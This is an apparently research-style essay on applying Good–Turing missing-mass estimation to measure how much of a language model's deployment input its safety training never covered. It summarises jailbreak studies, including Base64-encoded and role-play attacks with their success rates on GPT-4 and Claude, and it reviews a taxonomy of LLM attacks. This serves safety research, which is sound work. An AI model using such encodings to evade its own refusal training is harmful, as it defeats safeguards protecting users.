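# Estimating how much of a language model's input space its safety training never covered

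## What is being estimated, and why counting inputs is not enough

Safety training is meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests and behave safely. Developers collect or write requests, show the model the answers they want, and adjust it until it answers that way. The collection of requests is finite, and once the model is in use, people send it questions the developers didn't think of, questions in languages they don't speak, and occasionally prompts designed to get past the training. A developer who has trained on, say, a hundred thousand safety examples therefore has reason to ask how much of the input the model will receive resembles none of them.

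Ecologists face a version of this problem when they have netted a thousand butterflies and want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species they haven't caught. Alan Turing met the same problem while working on the Enigma cipher, as Berend and Kontorovich (2011) recount in *The Missing Mass Problem*. I. J. Good published Turing's method in 1953, and it is now called the Good–Turing estimator. It estimates this chance from the catch alone, using the number of species caught exactly once. Applying it to a language model requires carefully defining what corresponds to the butterfly, the species and the net.

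### Tokens, prompts and the stages of safety training

Before a model processes a prompt (the text a user sends), software splits it into a string of tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and a rate of about 1.25 tokens per English word. Meta's Llama 3 models have 128,256 entries, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025).

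Safety training usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. *Instella* (2025), which describes a small open model, used 2.3 million instruction-response pairs on many subjects for this stage. A preference stage follows, in which the model learns from two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model answers each harmful prompt several times, and when it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two become a training pair with the refusal preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers and a reward pushes it towards the better ones. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) mixed harmful and harmless prompts in this stage. Safety data nearly always includes harmless requests, because a model that saw only refusals would learn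 to refuse too much.

Published safety datasets vary a good deal in size. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports about 92 million tokens of safety data, roughly 0.22% of the tokens in the final fine-tuning run. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which introduces safety data before fine-tuning begins, uses about 185,000 distinct prompts, 77% of them labelled safe. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) extracts over 100,000 safety examples from the more than 939,000 examples in the fine-tuning mixture of Tülu 3, an open training recipe. Adding up the prompts from each training stage can overstate their variety, because stages can share prompts. The table of prompts in *Tulu 3* (2024) shows one safety source supplying the same 10,983 prompts to both fine-tuning and the preference stage. Size alone doesn't determine coverage, which is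 a share of some total that one must first define.

### Why the share of possible strings is useless

The most literal choice is a share of everything a user could type. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the number of strings exactly 20 tokens long (about 16 English words) is

128,256^20 ≈ 1.45 × 10^102.

A safety set of one million different prompts of that length covers a fraction of about 7 × 10^-97 of all possible prompts of that length. A set a million times larger covers about 7 × 10^-91. Both shares are effectively zero, as they would be for any safety dataset anyone could assemble, however careful or careless, and they shrink further as prompts get longer.

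The denominator consists almost entirely of strings that nobody sends. Picking 20 vocabulary entries at random produces a jumble of half-words from unrelated languages, scraps of program code and stray punctuation, and nearly all of the 10^102 strings look like this. If each of them counts as much as a real question about tax returns, gibberish almost entirely determines the estimate.

Arguments about sets of inputs can go wrong in a similar way without any arithmetic. *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) argues formally that the inputs in alignment data are a subset of those in pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text), and that an attacker can therefore use the inputs left over. It is plausible that some are left over, but the argument would hold equally well if those inputs had one chance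 in a trillion of ever turning up, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

### A probability under a named distribution

The useful quantity for a developer is the probability that the next input is unlike anything in the safety data. This probability is meaningful only if the deployment distribution is specified. The deployment distribution gives how likely each input is to reach the model in use, over a stated period and set of users. A coding assistant inside one company has a different deployment distribution from a public chatbot, even if both run the same model.

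The estimate also requires a rule for when two inputs count as the same. If changing a comma makes a prompt new, almost every long prompt is new. The estimate therefore groups inputs into kinds and treats all inputs of one kind as the same, much as ecologists group organisms into species. Suppose, unrealistically, that a chatbot only ever receives five kinds of input. Its developer has written 1,000 safety examples and separately drawn ten inputs at random from the chatbot's logs.

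| Kind of input | Deployment probability | Safety examples | Times seen in ten logged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Everyday question in English | 0.50 | 300 | 6 |
| B. Request for computer code | 0.25 | 100 | 3 |
| C. Everyday question in Spanish | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| D. Request for help with fraud, in English | 0.06 | 600 | 0 |
| E. Request for help with fraud, in Spanish | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The safety data has no example of C or E. The uncovered mass is the probability, under the deployment distribution, that an input belongs to a kind with no example in the safety data. Here it is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. Counting kinds would have given two out of five, or 40%, which is less useful.

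Statisticians have studied a closely related quantity called the missing mass. The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of all kinds that do not occur in it, under the distribution the sample came from. The ten logged inputs missed D and E, so their missing mass is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. In practice nobody knows the probabilities in the table's second column, so an estimator has to work without them.

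A kind with probability p fails to appear in n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so Berend and Kontorovich write the expected missing mass as the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds. For the five kinds above, it is about 0.103 after ten draws and about 0.0008 after a hundred. Hsu (2025) points out in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* that this expected value is also the probability that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen, which is what the developer was asking about.

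"Independent" here means that all the draws come from one fixed distribution and that none influences another. The logged inputs meet that condition by construction. The safety examples do not, because the developer decided to write 600 about fraud in English and none in Spanish. If the developer writes another 100,000 examples of kinds A, B and D, the uncovered mass stays at 0.19, whereas the missing mass of a growing random sample from the logs shrinks towards zero. Uncovered mass and missing mass are the same only when the safety data is an independent sample of deployment inputs.

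The uncovered mass in the toy example also depends heavily on the choice of kinds. It drops to 0.15 if fraud counts as one kind regardless of language, and to zero if language is ignored altogether. Some statisticians use a measure of distance instead of classes. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) studies the probability that a new point falls farther than a set distance from every sampled point. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves error bounds for estimating the probability that a new point falls near an item that appears a given number of times in the sample. This brings the mathematics closer to the everyday sense of "resembles", but someone still has to choose the distance.

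### Unseen, unsafe and findable

Uncovered mass concerns only whether an input was in the safety data, not whether the model behaves unsafely on it or whether an attacker can find it. People who worry about gaps in safety data often confuse these three questions.

A model can behave safely on inputs its safety training never covered, because models generalise from examples. A chatbot that has learned to refuse fraud in English may well refuse it in Spanish. Training aimed at something else can help too. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) reports safety gains after training on reasoning traps with no dedicated refusal objective, although some of the examples touched on safety and the experiments cannot isolate their effect. An example in the training data also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Even on a single prompt, behaviour can vary, because models choose their words partly at random.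 *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that some prompts with no failures in five tries did produce failures when the model answered many more times. *Jais 3* likewise reports that results for a minority of safety prompts differed from run to run.

It is better, then, to speak of a failure rate, the probability that the model answers unsafely over a stated set of inputs. If U is the uncovered mass, the laws of probability give

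overall failure rate = (1 − U) × failure rate on covered kinds + U × failure rate on uncovered kinds.

Suppose U = 0.19 and the model fails on one covered input in a thousand. If it never fails on uncovered kinds of input, its overall failure rate is about 0.08%. If it always fails on them, the rate is about 19%. A developer who knows U exactly still can't tell where in that range the rate falls, and can narrow the range only by testing the model on uncovered kinds.

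Attackers can concentrate on inputs that are rare in ordinary traffic. Kind E makes up 4% of that traffic, but a Spanish-speaking fraudster can choose to send only kind E inputs. An attacker with a good idea of where to look may quite easily find a weakness whose deployment probability is one in a billion. How easily depends on the attacker's knowledge, patience and tools, which the deployment distribution of ordinary users doesn't include.

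### Why coverage seemed to matter

The best-known reason for connecting unseen inputs with unsafe behavior comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is a rewritten request that gets an answer the model was trained to refuse. One explanation, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model gains abilities on kinds of input that safety training never covered. On those inputs, the model understands the request and follows it because its refusal training doesn't generalize to them.

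Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. When given 32 harmful prompts unaltered, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to none. A Base64 attack raised those rates to 34% and 38%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded text, and 91% of its answers were unclear. This suggests that the newer models were vulnerable because they were more capable, and Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Claude v1.3's other results seem consistent with this. It refused under every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, yet for each of the 32 prompts at least one other attack succeeded.

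If that account is right, uncovered mass is worth estimating, but the evidence for the account is indirect. Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data. They inferred that the safety data probably held nothing like Base64, partly because such inputs are so unnatural. A version of the attack that changed only the input succeeded much less often (9% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude), so unfamiliar input is unlikely to be the whole cause. Their other explanation is that a model's training to be helpful and fluent can conflict with its training to refuse. This applies equally to familiar inputs, and filling gaps in the data would not remove the conflict. The models tested also date from spring 2023, and later experiments on how far safety training generalises give more mixed results.

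### What has been measured so far

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the uncovered mass of a real language model's safety data, though there are related results, some of them quite close.

Good–Turing methods are familiar in language-model research, though none of the three papers discussed here applies them to safety inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the missing mass to reason about facts that appear only once in training data, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses unseen-species statistics to estimate how many theorems models have learned. *Forking* (2026) compares a Good–Turing prediction with the measured rate at which short stretches of text continue in ways not seen in the training text. The prediction was between 86% and 94% of the measured rate, so the approach can be fairly accurate on ordinary text, if somewhat low.

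In work on safety data, "coverage" means other things. The "data-coverage problem" in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) refers to prompts in the project's own collection for which the pipeline failed to produce an acceptable training answer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes closest to measuring a real safety dataset. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to identify features related to safety, then calculates the share of them that at least one training example activates. Examples written to activate particular features covered 99.74% of the target features, while sampling from the existing WildJailbreak dataset left substantial gaps. But every feature counts equally, however rarely real users would activate it, so the figure is not the probability of any event in deployment.

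The training results in *Qwen-Scope* also give a reason not to treat coverage as a measure of safety. Replacing half of the 8,000 safety examples with the targeted ones raised overall safety accuracy from 71.75% to 77.75%, but the success rate of harmful requests also rose, from 22% to 24%. The whole gain in accuracy came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests.

The closest attempts to estimate how likely a deployed system is to meet thinly covered inputs concern systems other than language models. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studies wearable motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions, and *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) studies a company's purchasing records. Doing the same for a chatbot would require a sample of real deployment inputs and a rule that sorts both the sample and the safety data into the same categories, and the dataset sizes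 that developers publish provide neither.

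## Choosing the distribution and deciding which inputs count as the same

An estimate of the uncovered mass is only as good as the chosen deployment distribution and the grouping of inputs into kinds, and the grouping usually has the larger effect. An analyst can move the estimate for the same sample almost anywhere between 0 and 1 by making the kinds finer or coarser.

### Whose inputs

The obvious source for the distribution is the developer's own logs. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses 249,834 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. That was sensible for a study of how people work with AI, but a safety estimate has to include those conversations. The effect of removing them can be bounded. Suppose the cleaned sample has an uncovered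 mass of 0.02 and the cleaning removed 5% of traffic. The uncovered mass for all traffic is then 0.019 if the safety data covers everything removed, and 0.069 if it covers none of it. The sample also leaves out everyone who uses the model through other software.

Researchers outside AI companies often ask users to donate their chat histories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in four countries of the Global South. Each person contributed about 162 conversations on average, so individual habits strongly affect the sample. People with something to hide may also be less willing to donate.

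Public chat collections are easier to get but harder to interpret. WildChat is a large public set of conversations with OpenAI's models. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the smaller of the two versions of its newer release has 3.20 million conversations because its makers removed 1.54 million toxic ones. That version is missing about a third of the conversations, and they are the ones most relevant to a safety estimate. Automated use also distorts the collection. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports large spikes in traffic after September 2024, which shrink by more than half when templated conversations are excluded. Whether to exclude them depends on the deployment, because scripted inputs belong in the distribution if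 scripts will call the model.

Red-team submissions come from people trying to make a model misbehave, so they include inputs that cleaned logs lack. But their frequencies depend on what the participants knew, what the organisers rewarded, and which prompts were popular at the time. *WildChat* (2024) found that many of the jailbreaks its users sent were exact copies of prompts circulating online. A missing mass computed from red-team submissions is the probability that the next submission will be new, which is little help in predicting whether an ordinary user's next input will be new.

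When a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, each input depends on what the agent did before. The analyst has to decide whether to count steps or whole tasks. In the purchasing records that Pal and Bhattacharya studied, 72.2% of steps met one set of conditions for automation, but only 49.6% of cases consisted entirely of such steps. People and conventional software produced those records, and an agent that makes different choices will face situations that the records may hardly contain.

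### From exact strings to broad topics

The Good–Turing estimate is f1/n, where f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the sample size (the next section derives it). The ten logged inputs from the toy chatbot show how much the estimate depends on the definition of a kind.

| Rule for "the same kind" | Times each kind appears | Singletons | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text, with no two inputs alike | ten kinds, once each | 10 | 1.0 |
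| The five kinds, with language | 6, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Topic only, ignoring language | 7, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last estimate is too low by chance, because fraud didn't appear in the ten draws. Still, the chatbot and its users are the same in every row.

Real logs are similar, although people repeat themselves more than one might expect. The smaller WildChat release has 3,199,860 conversations, of which 330,778 are extra copies, leaving 2,869,082 distinct conversations. At most 330,778 of these can occur more than once, so at least 2,538,304 occur exactly once. If conversations count as the same only when their text is identical, the Good–Turing estimate must therefore lie between 0.79 and 0.90.

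*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* then applies a looser rule, removing conversations that share frequently repeated seven-word sequences. This reduces the English conversations left after the earlier steps from 1,016,665 to 247,830. If conversations built on a common template count as the same input, only the remaining conversations can be singletons, so the estimate for this English subset is at most 0.24.

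A still looser rule counts prompts as the same if their meanings are similar. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues, in *How Many User Prompts are New?*, used embeddings to match prompts from 355,575 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter a prompt and judge two models' answers. They treated two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day.

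Dunlap and colleagues observed that the share of new prompts first fell and then settled at 70–80%, and they expect it to stay there. It could not stay there forever if the prompts were independent draws from one fixed distribution. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* proves that, under mild conditions, the probability that a new draw lands far from every earlier one shrinks to zero as the sample grows. So either the decline was too slow to see over eight months, or what people ask keeps changing.

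Topics are at the coarse end. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* sorts each country's conversations into 500 clusters of similar embeddings and merges these into about 50 topics. With so many conversations and so few topics, probably no topic would contain just one conversation, so the estimate would be close to zero.

The usual clustering algorithm assigns every input to the nearest cluster, so no future input can count as a new kind and the missing mass is zero by construction. The health study partly avoids this because it reassigns conversations from doubtful clusters only when they are close enough to an existing topic. It excludes the rest from its analysis by topic. These conversations are typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or code-heavy, and they may be the most interesting part of the data for a coverage estimate.

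Combining several broad descriptions soon makes the kinds very narrow again. The Claude.ai data has 185 clusters of user requests, 153 countries and 123 learning concepts, which give about 3.5 million combinations, nearly 14 for every conversation in the sample. Even if each conversation fell into a different combination, about 93% would be empty. Adding language multiplies the number further. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports over 100 languages, with slightly more than half the data in English. An analyst who also distinguishes format (plain text or Base64, say) and framing (a direct question or a role-play) ends up with kinds almost as narrow as exact strings.

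### Why merging kinds can only lower the figure

Suppose an analyst counts fraud in English and fraud in Spanish as one kind of input. The merged kind lacks a safety example only if both of its parts lacked one. Merging can therefore reduce the total probability of uncovered inputs but cannot increase it.

Merging kinds cannot raise the estimate either, because it never increases the number of singletons. A merged kind is a singleton only if one of its parts appeared once and the others did not appear at all. Splitting kinds can raise the uncovered mass or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

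This ordering applies only when one set of kinds subdivides the other. Topics and languages cut across each other, so we can't know in advance which gives the higher figure. Where the ordering does apply, an analyst can get a more reassuring figure by merging kinds or a more alarming one by splitting them, without any new data.

### Blind-spot mass and its missing zeros

The most explicit attempt to turn these ideas into a deployment measure is the blind-spot mass of Pal and colleagues, published in April 2026. They call the kinds "states". If P(x) is the probability of state x in deployment and N(x) is the number of times it appears in a sample of n, then

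B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ.

The support threshold τ is the number of examples a state needs before it counts as adequately supported. At τ = 1, B is the missing mass. Higher thresholds make sense because a state with one example among 100,000 is hardly covered. Pal and colleagues also define a version that weights each state's probability by its consequences. In their illustration, a fall gets five times the weight of walking.

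They first tested the measure on wearable motion sensors. They cut two subjects' recordings from PAMAP2, a public dataset of people performing everyday activities, into 1,533 five-second windows. A new window started every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data and are not independent. Defining the state by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six bins, gave 44 observed states, and then adding the intensity of movement, in three bins, gave 78. Each refinement necessarily raised blind-spot mass because the sample stayed the same.

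Pal and colleagues' headline result, a blind-spot mass of 0.949 at τ = 5, comes from a different dataset. It consists of 1,674 windows of in-house sensor data, with tilt and movement cut into still finer bins. They got 0.949 again on 275 admissions from a public hospital database, where they defined the state as the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They conclude that thin support for most of the deployment distribution is a general property of machine learning systems.

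There is a problem with the calculation. Although the paper presents the measure as a Good–Turing estimate, its results use "plug-in" frequencies, meaning that N(x)/n stands in for P(x). A state that never appeared gets a probability of zero. The computed value at τ = 1 is therefore zero for every possible dataset, and that is the very quantity Good and Turing set out to estimate. Writing f2 for the number of states seen twice, and so on, the two calculations are

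plug-in value at τ = (1·f1 + 2·f2 + … + (τ − 1)·f(τ−1)) / n

Good–Turing value at τ = (1·f1 + 2·f2 + … + τ·f(τ)) / n.

The plug-in value at τ is thus the Good–Turing value at τ − 1. The reported 0.949 is the Good–Turing value for a threshold of four. The value for five would be the same or higher, so the error doesn't make the result look worse than it should. It does leave unseen states out of every published number.

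The match between the two domains to three decimal places is little evidence of a common law, because both sets of states were free choices. In the hospital data, 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions fall in diagnosis groups with fewer than five cases. The other 14 can fill at most two groups of five or more. In the sensor data, about 1,589 windows must lie in states with no more than four windows each, which requires nearly 400 states for only 12 activities. The paper describes these finer bins only in words. If each activity had been a single state, the five activities that Pal and colleagues tabulate would have contributed nothing to the sensor figure at τ = 5, since each has over a hundred windows. Using finer bins could only have raised that figure. A shorter diagnosis code would have merged groups, which could only have lowered the hospital figure.

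Pal and colleagues also derive an "accuracy ceiling", which is the failure-rate formula from the previous section with accuracy in place of failure. It therefore gives an upper limit only after someone measures or assumes the accuracy in thinly supported states.

### The same measure on a much larger log

The companion study by Pal and Bhattacharya, from March 2026, uses far more data: 1,595,923 events from 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. It also reports the effect of refinement more fully. The study measures states, which describe the current situation, and state–action pairs, which also include the next step taken. The pairs matter more for an agent, which has to choose a step as well as recognise its situation. The results at a threshold of 1,000 examples follow.

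| What defines a state | States | Blind mass over states | State–action pairs | Blind mass over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 42 | 0.0021 | 498 | 0.0324 |
| Also item type and a goods-receipt flag | 190 | 0.0212 | 1,217 | 0.0681 |
| Also value and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 0.0460 | 3,262 | 0.1253 |

Refining the states from 42 to 668 nearly quadrupled the blind mass over pairs. The rise from 0.0165 to 0.1253 in the abstract comes from increasing the threshold from 50 to 1,000, with 668 states in both cases. It could be mistaken for an effect of the refinement, which the abstract mentions just before it. These are also plug-in values.

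Pal and Bhattacharya also simulated an agent that took the most common next step in each state, except where a rule called for human review. They estimated those steps from the first 80% of cases and tested the agent on the remaining 20%. On average, its accuracy at each step was within 3.4 percentage points of the prediction. This is good evidence that past frequencies predict routine decisions in that company, but it doesn't show whether errors are more common for pairs with little supporting data.

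### Kinds taken from a taxonomy

An analyst can also borrow a list of kinds from experts instead of deriving the kinds from data. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built such a list for attacks on language models. They used a model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from the security literature, merged these into 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted them into a taxonomy with 507 end categories, or leaves. They found one well-known attack under 29 names across 376 papers, which shows why names make poor kinds.

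Of the 507 leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers wrote the other 106, about 21%, themselves, from other security literature and by reasoning about possible threats. Each leaf counts equally, however common the attack, and an attack nobody thought of has no leaf. The 21% therefore doesn't measure how much of the attack landscape is unseen, and it has no direct connection to the probability of meeting a new attack.

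The audit also shows how much the level of detail matters. Iyer and colleagues arrange the leaves in a grid of 24 cells, defined by what the attacker wants and which defence the attack gets around. Three major public benchmarks together test at most six cells, which contain about 80% of the leaves. The benchmarks therefore cover at most 25% of the attack landscape if one counts cells, but about 80% if one counts leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because they think the leaves reflect research attention more than danger, though they acknowledge that their categories are "design choices, not natural kinds". Their argument is reasonable as one about priorities, but there is no more reason to expect equal weights for cells to match real frequencies than equal weights for leaves.

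Finer categories are also harder to apply consistently. When two experts independently sorted 115 attacks, they agreed on the grid cell for 86.1% and on the leaf for only 70.4%. Two language models sorting 200 attacks agreed on 80.5% of cells and 63.0% of leaves. Such mistakes can badly distort a Good–Turing estimate, because a common input put into an otherwise empty category looks like a rare one. Suppose a classifier misplaces 1% of 100,000 logged inputs. If each mistake landed alone in an empty category, it would add 1,000 false singletons and raise the estimate by 0.01, ten times a true missing mass of 0.001.

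### Which differences matter to the model

So far the kinds have depended on what people consider similar. Dunlap and colleagues set their threshold by reading pairs of prompts and judging when two were the same request, and the health study's topics came from looking for natural breaks in a diagram. A language model's behavior may not follow the same divisions. A request for help with fraud and its Base64 encoding have the same topic, yet in the 2023 jailbreak experiments GPT-4 could respond very differently to such pairs. A misplaced comma often makes no difference. The most serious objection to the whole approach, it seems to me, is that nobody has a complete list of the differences that matter, and without one it is hard to say what an uncovered mass of 0.2 is a fraction of.

 

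The best way to group prompts into kinds is by the model's behaviour, so that the failure rate is roughly the same for every prompt within a kind. Suppose a model fails on 2% of its answers to 100 prompts of one kind. If it fails about one time in fifty on each prompt, testing a few of them reveals a lot about the rest. If it always fails on two prompts and never on the other 98, the kind combines inputs that the model treats differently and needs to be split. An analyst can tell these cases apart by having the model answer each prompt many times and checking whether failure rates differ between prompts by more than chance would explain.

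Similar embeddings only partly meet this standard. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* took safety prompts that had produced no failures in five answers and used embeddings and other features of the text to rank them by how likely they seemed to produce one later. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Similar prompts therefore tend to behave alike, but most of the hidden failures were outside the top 10%.

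A rule for sorting inputs into kinds has to meet other conditions besides uniform behaviour within each kind. The analyst should fix the rule before seeing the results, since otherwise they could put all the failures into one conveniently small kind. The rule also has to sort safety examples and deployment inputs in the same way, allow for inputs that fit no kind, and be clear enough for independent labellers to agree. Even then, testing for uniform behaviour works only for differences somebody has thought to vary. A kind called "fraud" may look uniform until someone encodes the requests in Base64, and it may stop being uniform when the developer replaces the model. Software testers have tried defining kinds by a network's internal activity or by combinations of input features, and a later section covers the results.

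No single level of detail is clearly right, so it makes sense to report several. Hierarchies like the one Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang built for Chatbot Arena prompts in *Arena Explorer* already provide these levels. If the uncovered mass were 0.001 by topic but 0.3 by topic, language and format together, the developer would know that the gap was mostly familiar topics in unfamiliar forms, and could test those forms first.

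The distance-based estimate is the share of sampled inputs that lie farther than a chosen distance from all the others. An analyst can likewise plot this estimate against the distance. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* proves that its root-mean-square error is at most √(7/n) for n independently drawn inputs, whatever the distance. With 10,000 inputs, that bound is about 0.026, and changing the distance can change the estimate by far more.

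## Computing the Good–Turing estimate and its margin of error

The German navy's Enigma machines used a three-letter sequence as part of their key. Operators chose it from a book that listed every such sequence in random order. They often chose one that somebody had used before, because a book tends to fall open where its binding is creased. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Turing had a sample of used sequences and wanted to know the chance that the current, unknown sequence was in it. The missing mass is one minus that chance.

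Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) report in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* that Turing showed Good a simple argument for why the method works, but that Good later forgot the details. Good justified the formula differently in his 1953 paper. A short derivation of the formula leaves out one observation at a time.

### Leaving out one prompt at a time

Suppose a developer samples n prompts independently from the deployment distribution, then removes each prompt in turn and checks whether its kind still occurs among the other n − 1. The removed prompt is new to the rest exactly when it is a singleton, meaning the only prompt of its kind in the sample. If the sample contains f1 singletons, the share of prompts that are new to the rest is f1/n.

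Each removal imitates the event that the developer cares about, the arrival of one more prompt. The removed prompt comes from the same distribution as the others and is independent of them, so the probability that it is new equals the expected missing mass of a sample of n − 1 prompts. For kinds with probabilities p, this gives

expected value of f1/n = sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1).

The developer has n prompts, however, and the expected missing mass after n prompts is the sum of p(1 − p)^n. Subtracting one from the other gives the average error:

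average error = sum of p²(1 − p)^(n−1) = (1/n) × expected total probability of the kinds seen exactly once.

A total probability lies between 0 and 1, so the average error lies between 0 and 1/n. McAllester and Schapire prove this bound. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes a sample with one prompt fewer.

For the toy chatbot with five kinds of input, the Good–Turing estimate would average 0.117 over many samples of ten inputs, and the missing mass would average 0.103. The gap of 0.014 is well below the limit of 1/10.

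### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer draws 10,000 prompts independently from a chatbot's logs, writes a safe answer to each, and uses the result as the entire safety dataset. In this idealised case the uncovered mass equals the missing mass. The developer sorts the prompts into kinds and finds

f1 = 1,200, f2 = 400, f3 = 200, f4 = 120.

The Good–Turing estimate is 1,200/10,000 = 0.12, so roughly one future prompt in eight should be of a kind that the dataset lacks.

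Removing prompts one at a time also gives estimates for kinds that did appear. If a kind appeared k + 1 times, removing one of its prompts leaves k, so the estimated total probability of all kinds seen k times is (k + 1) × f(k+1)/n.

| Times a kind was seen | Number of kinds | Share of the sample | Estimated share of future prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
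| 2 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.048 |

The singletons make up 12% of the dataset but probably only 8% of future traffic, because a rare kind that turns up once gets a share of 1/10,000 in the sample even if its true probability is far lower. Dividing the second row's 0.08 by the sample size of 10,000 gives the average error of the main estimate, about 0.000008. If the developer wants at least four examples of a kind before calling it covered, nearly a third of future prompts fall short, since the last column adds up to 0.308.

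These figures assume that each prompt belongs to exactly one kind. If the developer instead counts prompts as alike when they are close, one prompt may be close to several others that are not close to one another. Yi proves that this overlap increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. With 10,000 prompts, Yi's bound on the root-mean-square error is about 0.049 in estimating the probability that a new prompt falls near something seen exactly once.

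### A guarantee that holds for every distribution

The average error describes what happens over many samples, and the developer has only one. McAllester and Ortiz proved a bound for single samples in 2003, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* restates with a short proof. Whatever the distribution, with probability at least 1 − γ,

|missing mass − f1/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

The proof adds up three possible errors. First, the estimate is too high on average by at most 1/n. Second, the missing mass of a particular sample rarely differs from its average by more than √(ln(4/γ)/n). Third, the number of singletons, f1, can also differ from its average. Replacing one prompt changes f1 by at most 2, so a standard inequality gives a further margin of √2 × √(ln(4/γ)/n). The factor 2.42 is 1 + √2, rounded up.

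For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05. In the example, the three parts are 0.0001, 0.0209 and 0.0296, which add up to a margin of about 0.051. The 95% confidence interval for the missing mass is therefore 0.069 to 0.171. This means that if the developer drew many samples of 10,000 and computed an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the missing mass of their own sample.

This was a large improvement on McAllester and Schapire's original two-sided bound, which gives a useless margin of 0.79 in the example. They also proved a tighter bound for the upper side alone, which puts the upper limit at 0.212.

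A margin of 0.051 is tolerable when the estimate is 0.12, but a developer who hopes to show that the gap is tiny will find it very wide. Suppose the sample contains no singletons at all, so that the estimate is zero. The margin stays the same, because it depends only on n and γ. To certify a missing mass below 0.001 at 95% confidence, the developer needs

n ≈ ln(80) × (2.42/0.001)² ≈ 26 million prompts,

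every one of them sorted into a kind, and still without a single singleton. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, certifying 0.0001 would take a hundred times as many.

Part of this sample requirement comes from the method of proof. Chang and colleagues describe a newer guarantee, published by Favaro and Naulet in 2024, whose width also depends on the number of distinct kinds in the sample. In the running example, its upper margin is wider than the older bound's, at 0.07 to 0.08 depending on how many kinds appeared five or more times. But if a sample contains 1,000 kinds and no singletons, about 580,000 prompts are enough to certify a missing mass below 0.001, which is far fewer than 26 million but still a lot to label.

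### Narrower intervals from the same counts

Typical errors are much smaller than these guarantees suggest. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate. For large n it is approximately the average value of

(1/n) × [2f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)].

Putting the example's counts into the formula gives (0.08 + 0.1056)/10,000, or about 0.0000186. The square root is 0.0043, less than a tenth of the guaranteed margin.

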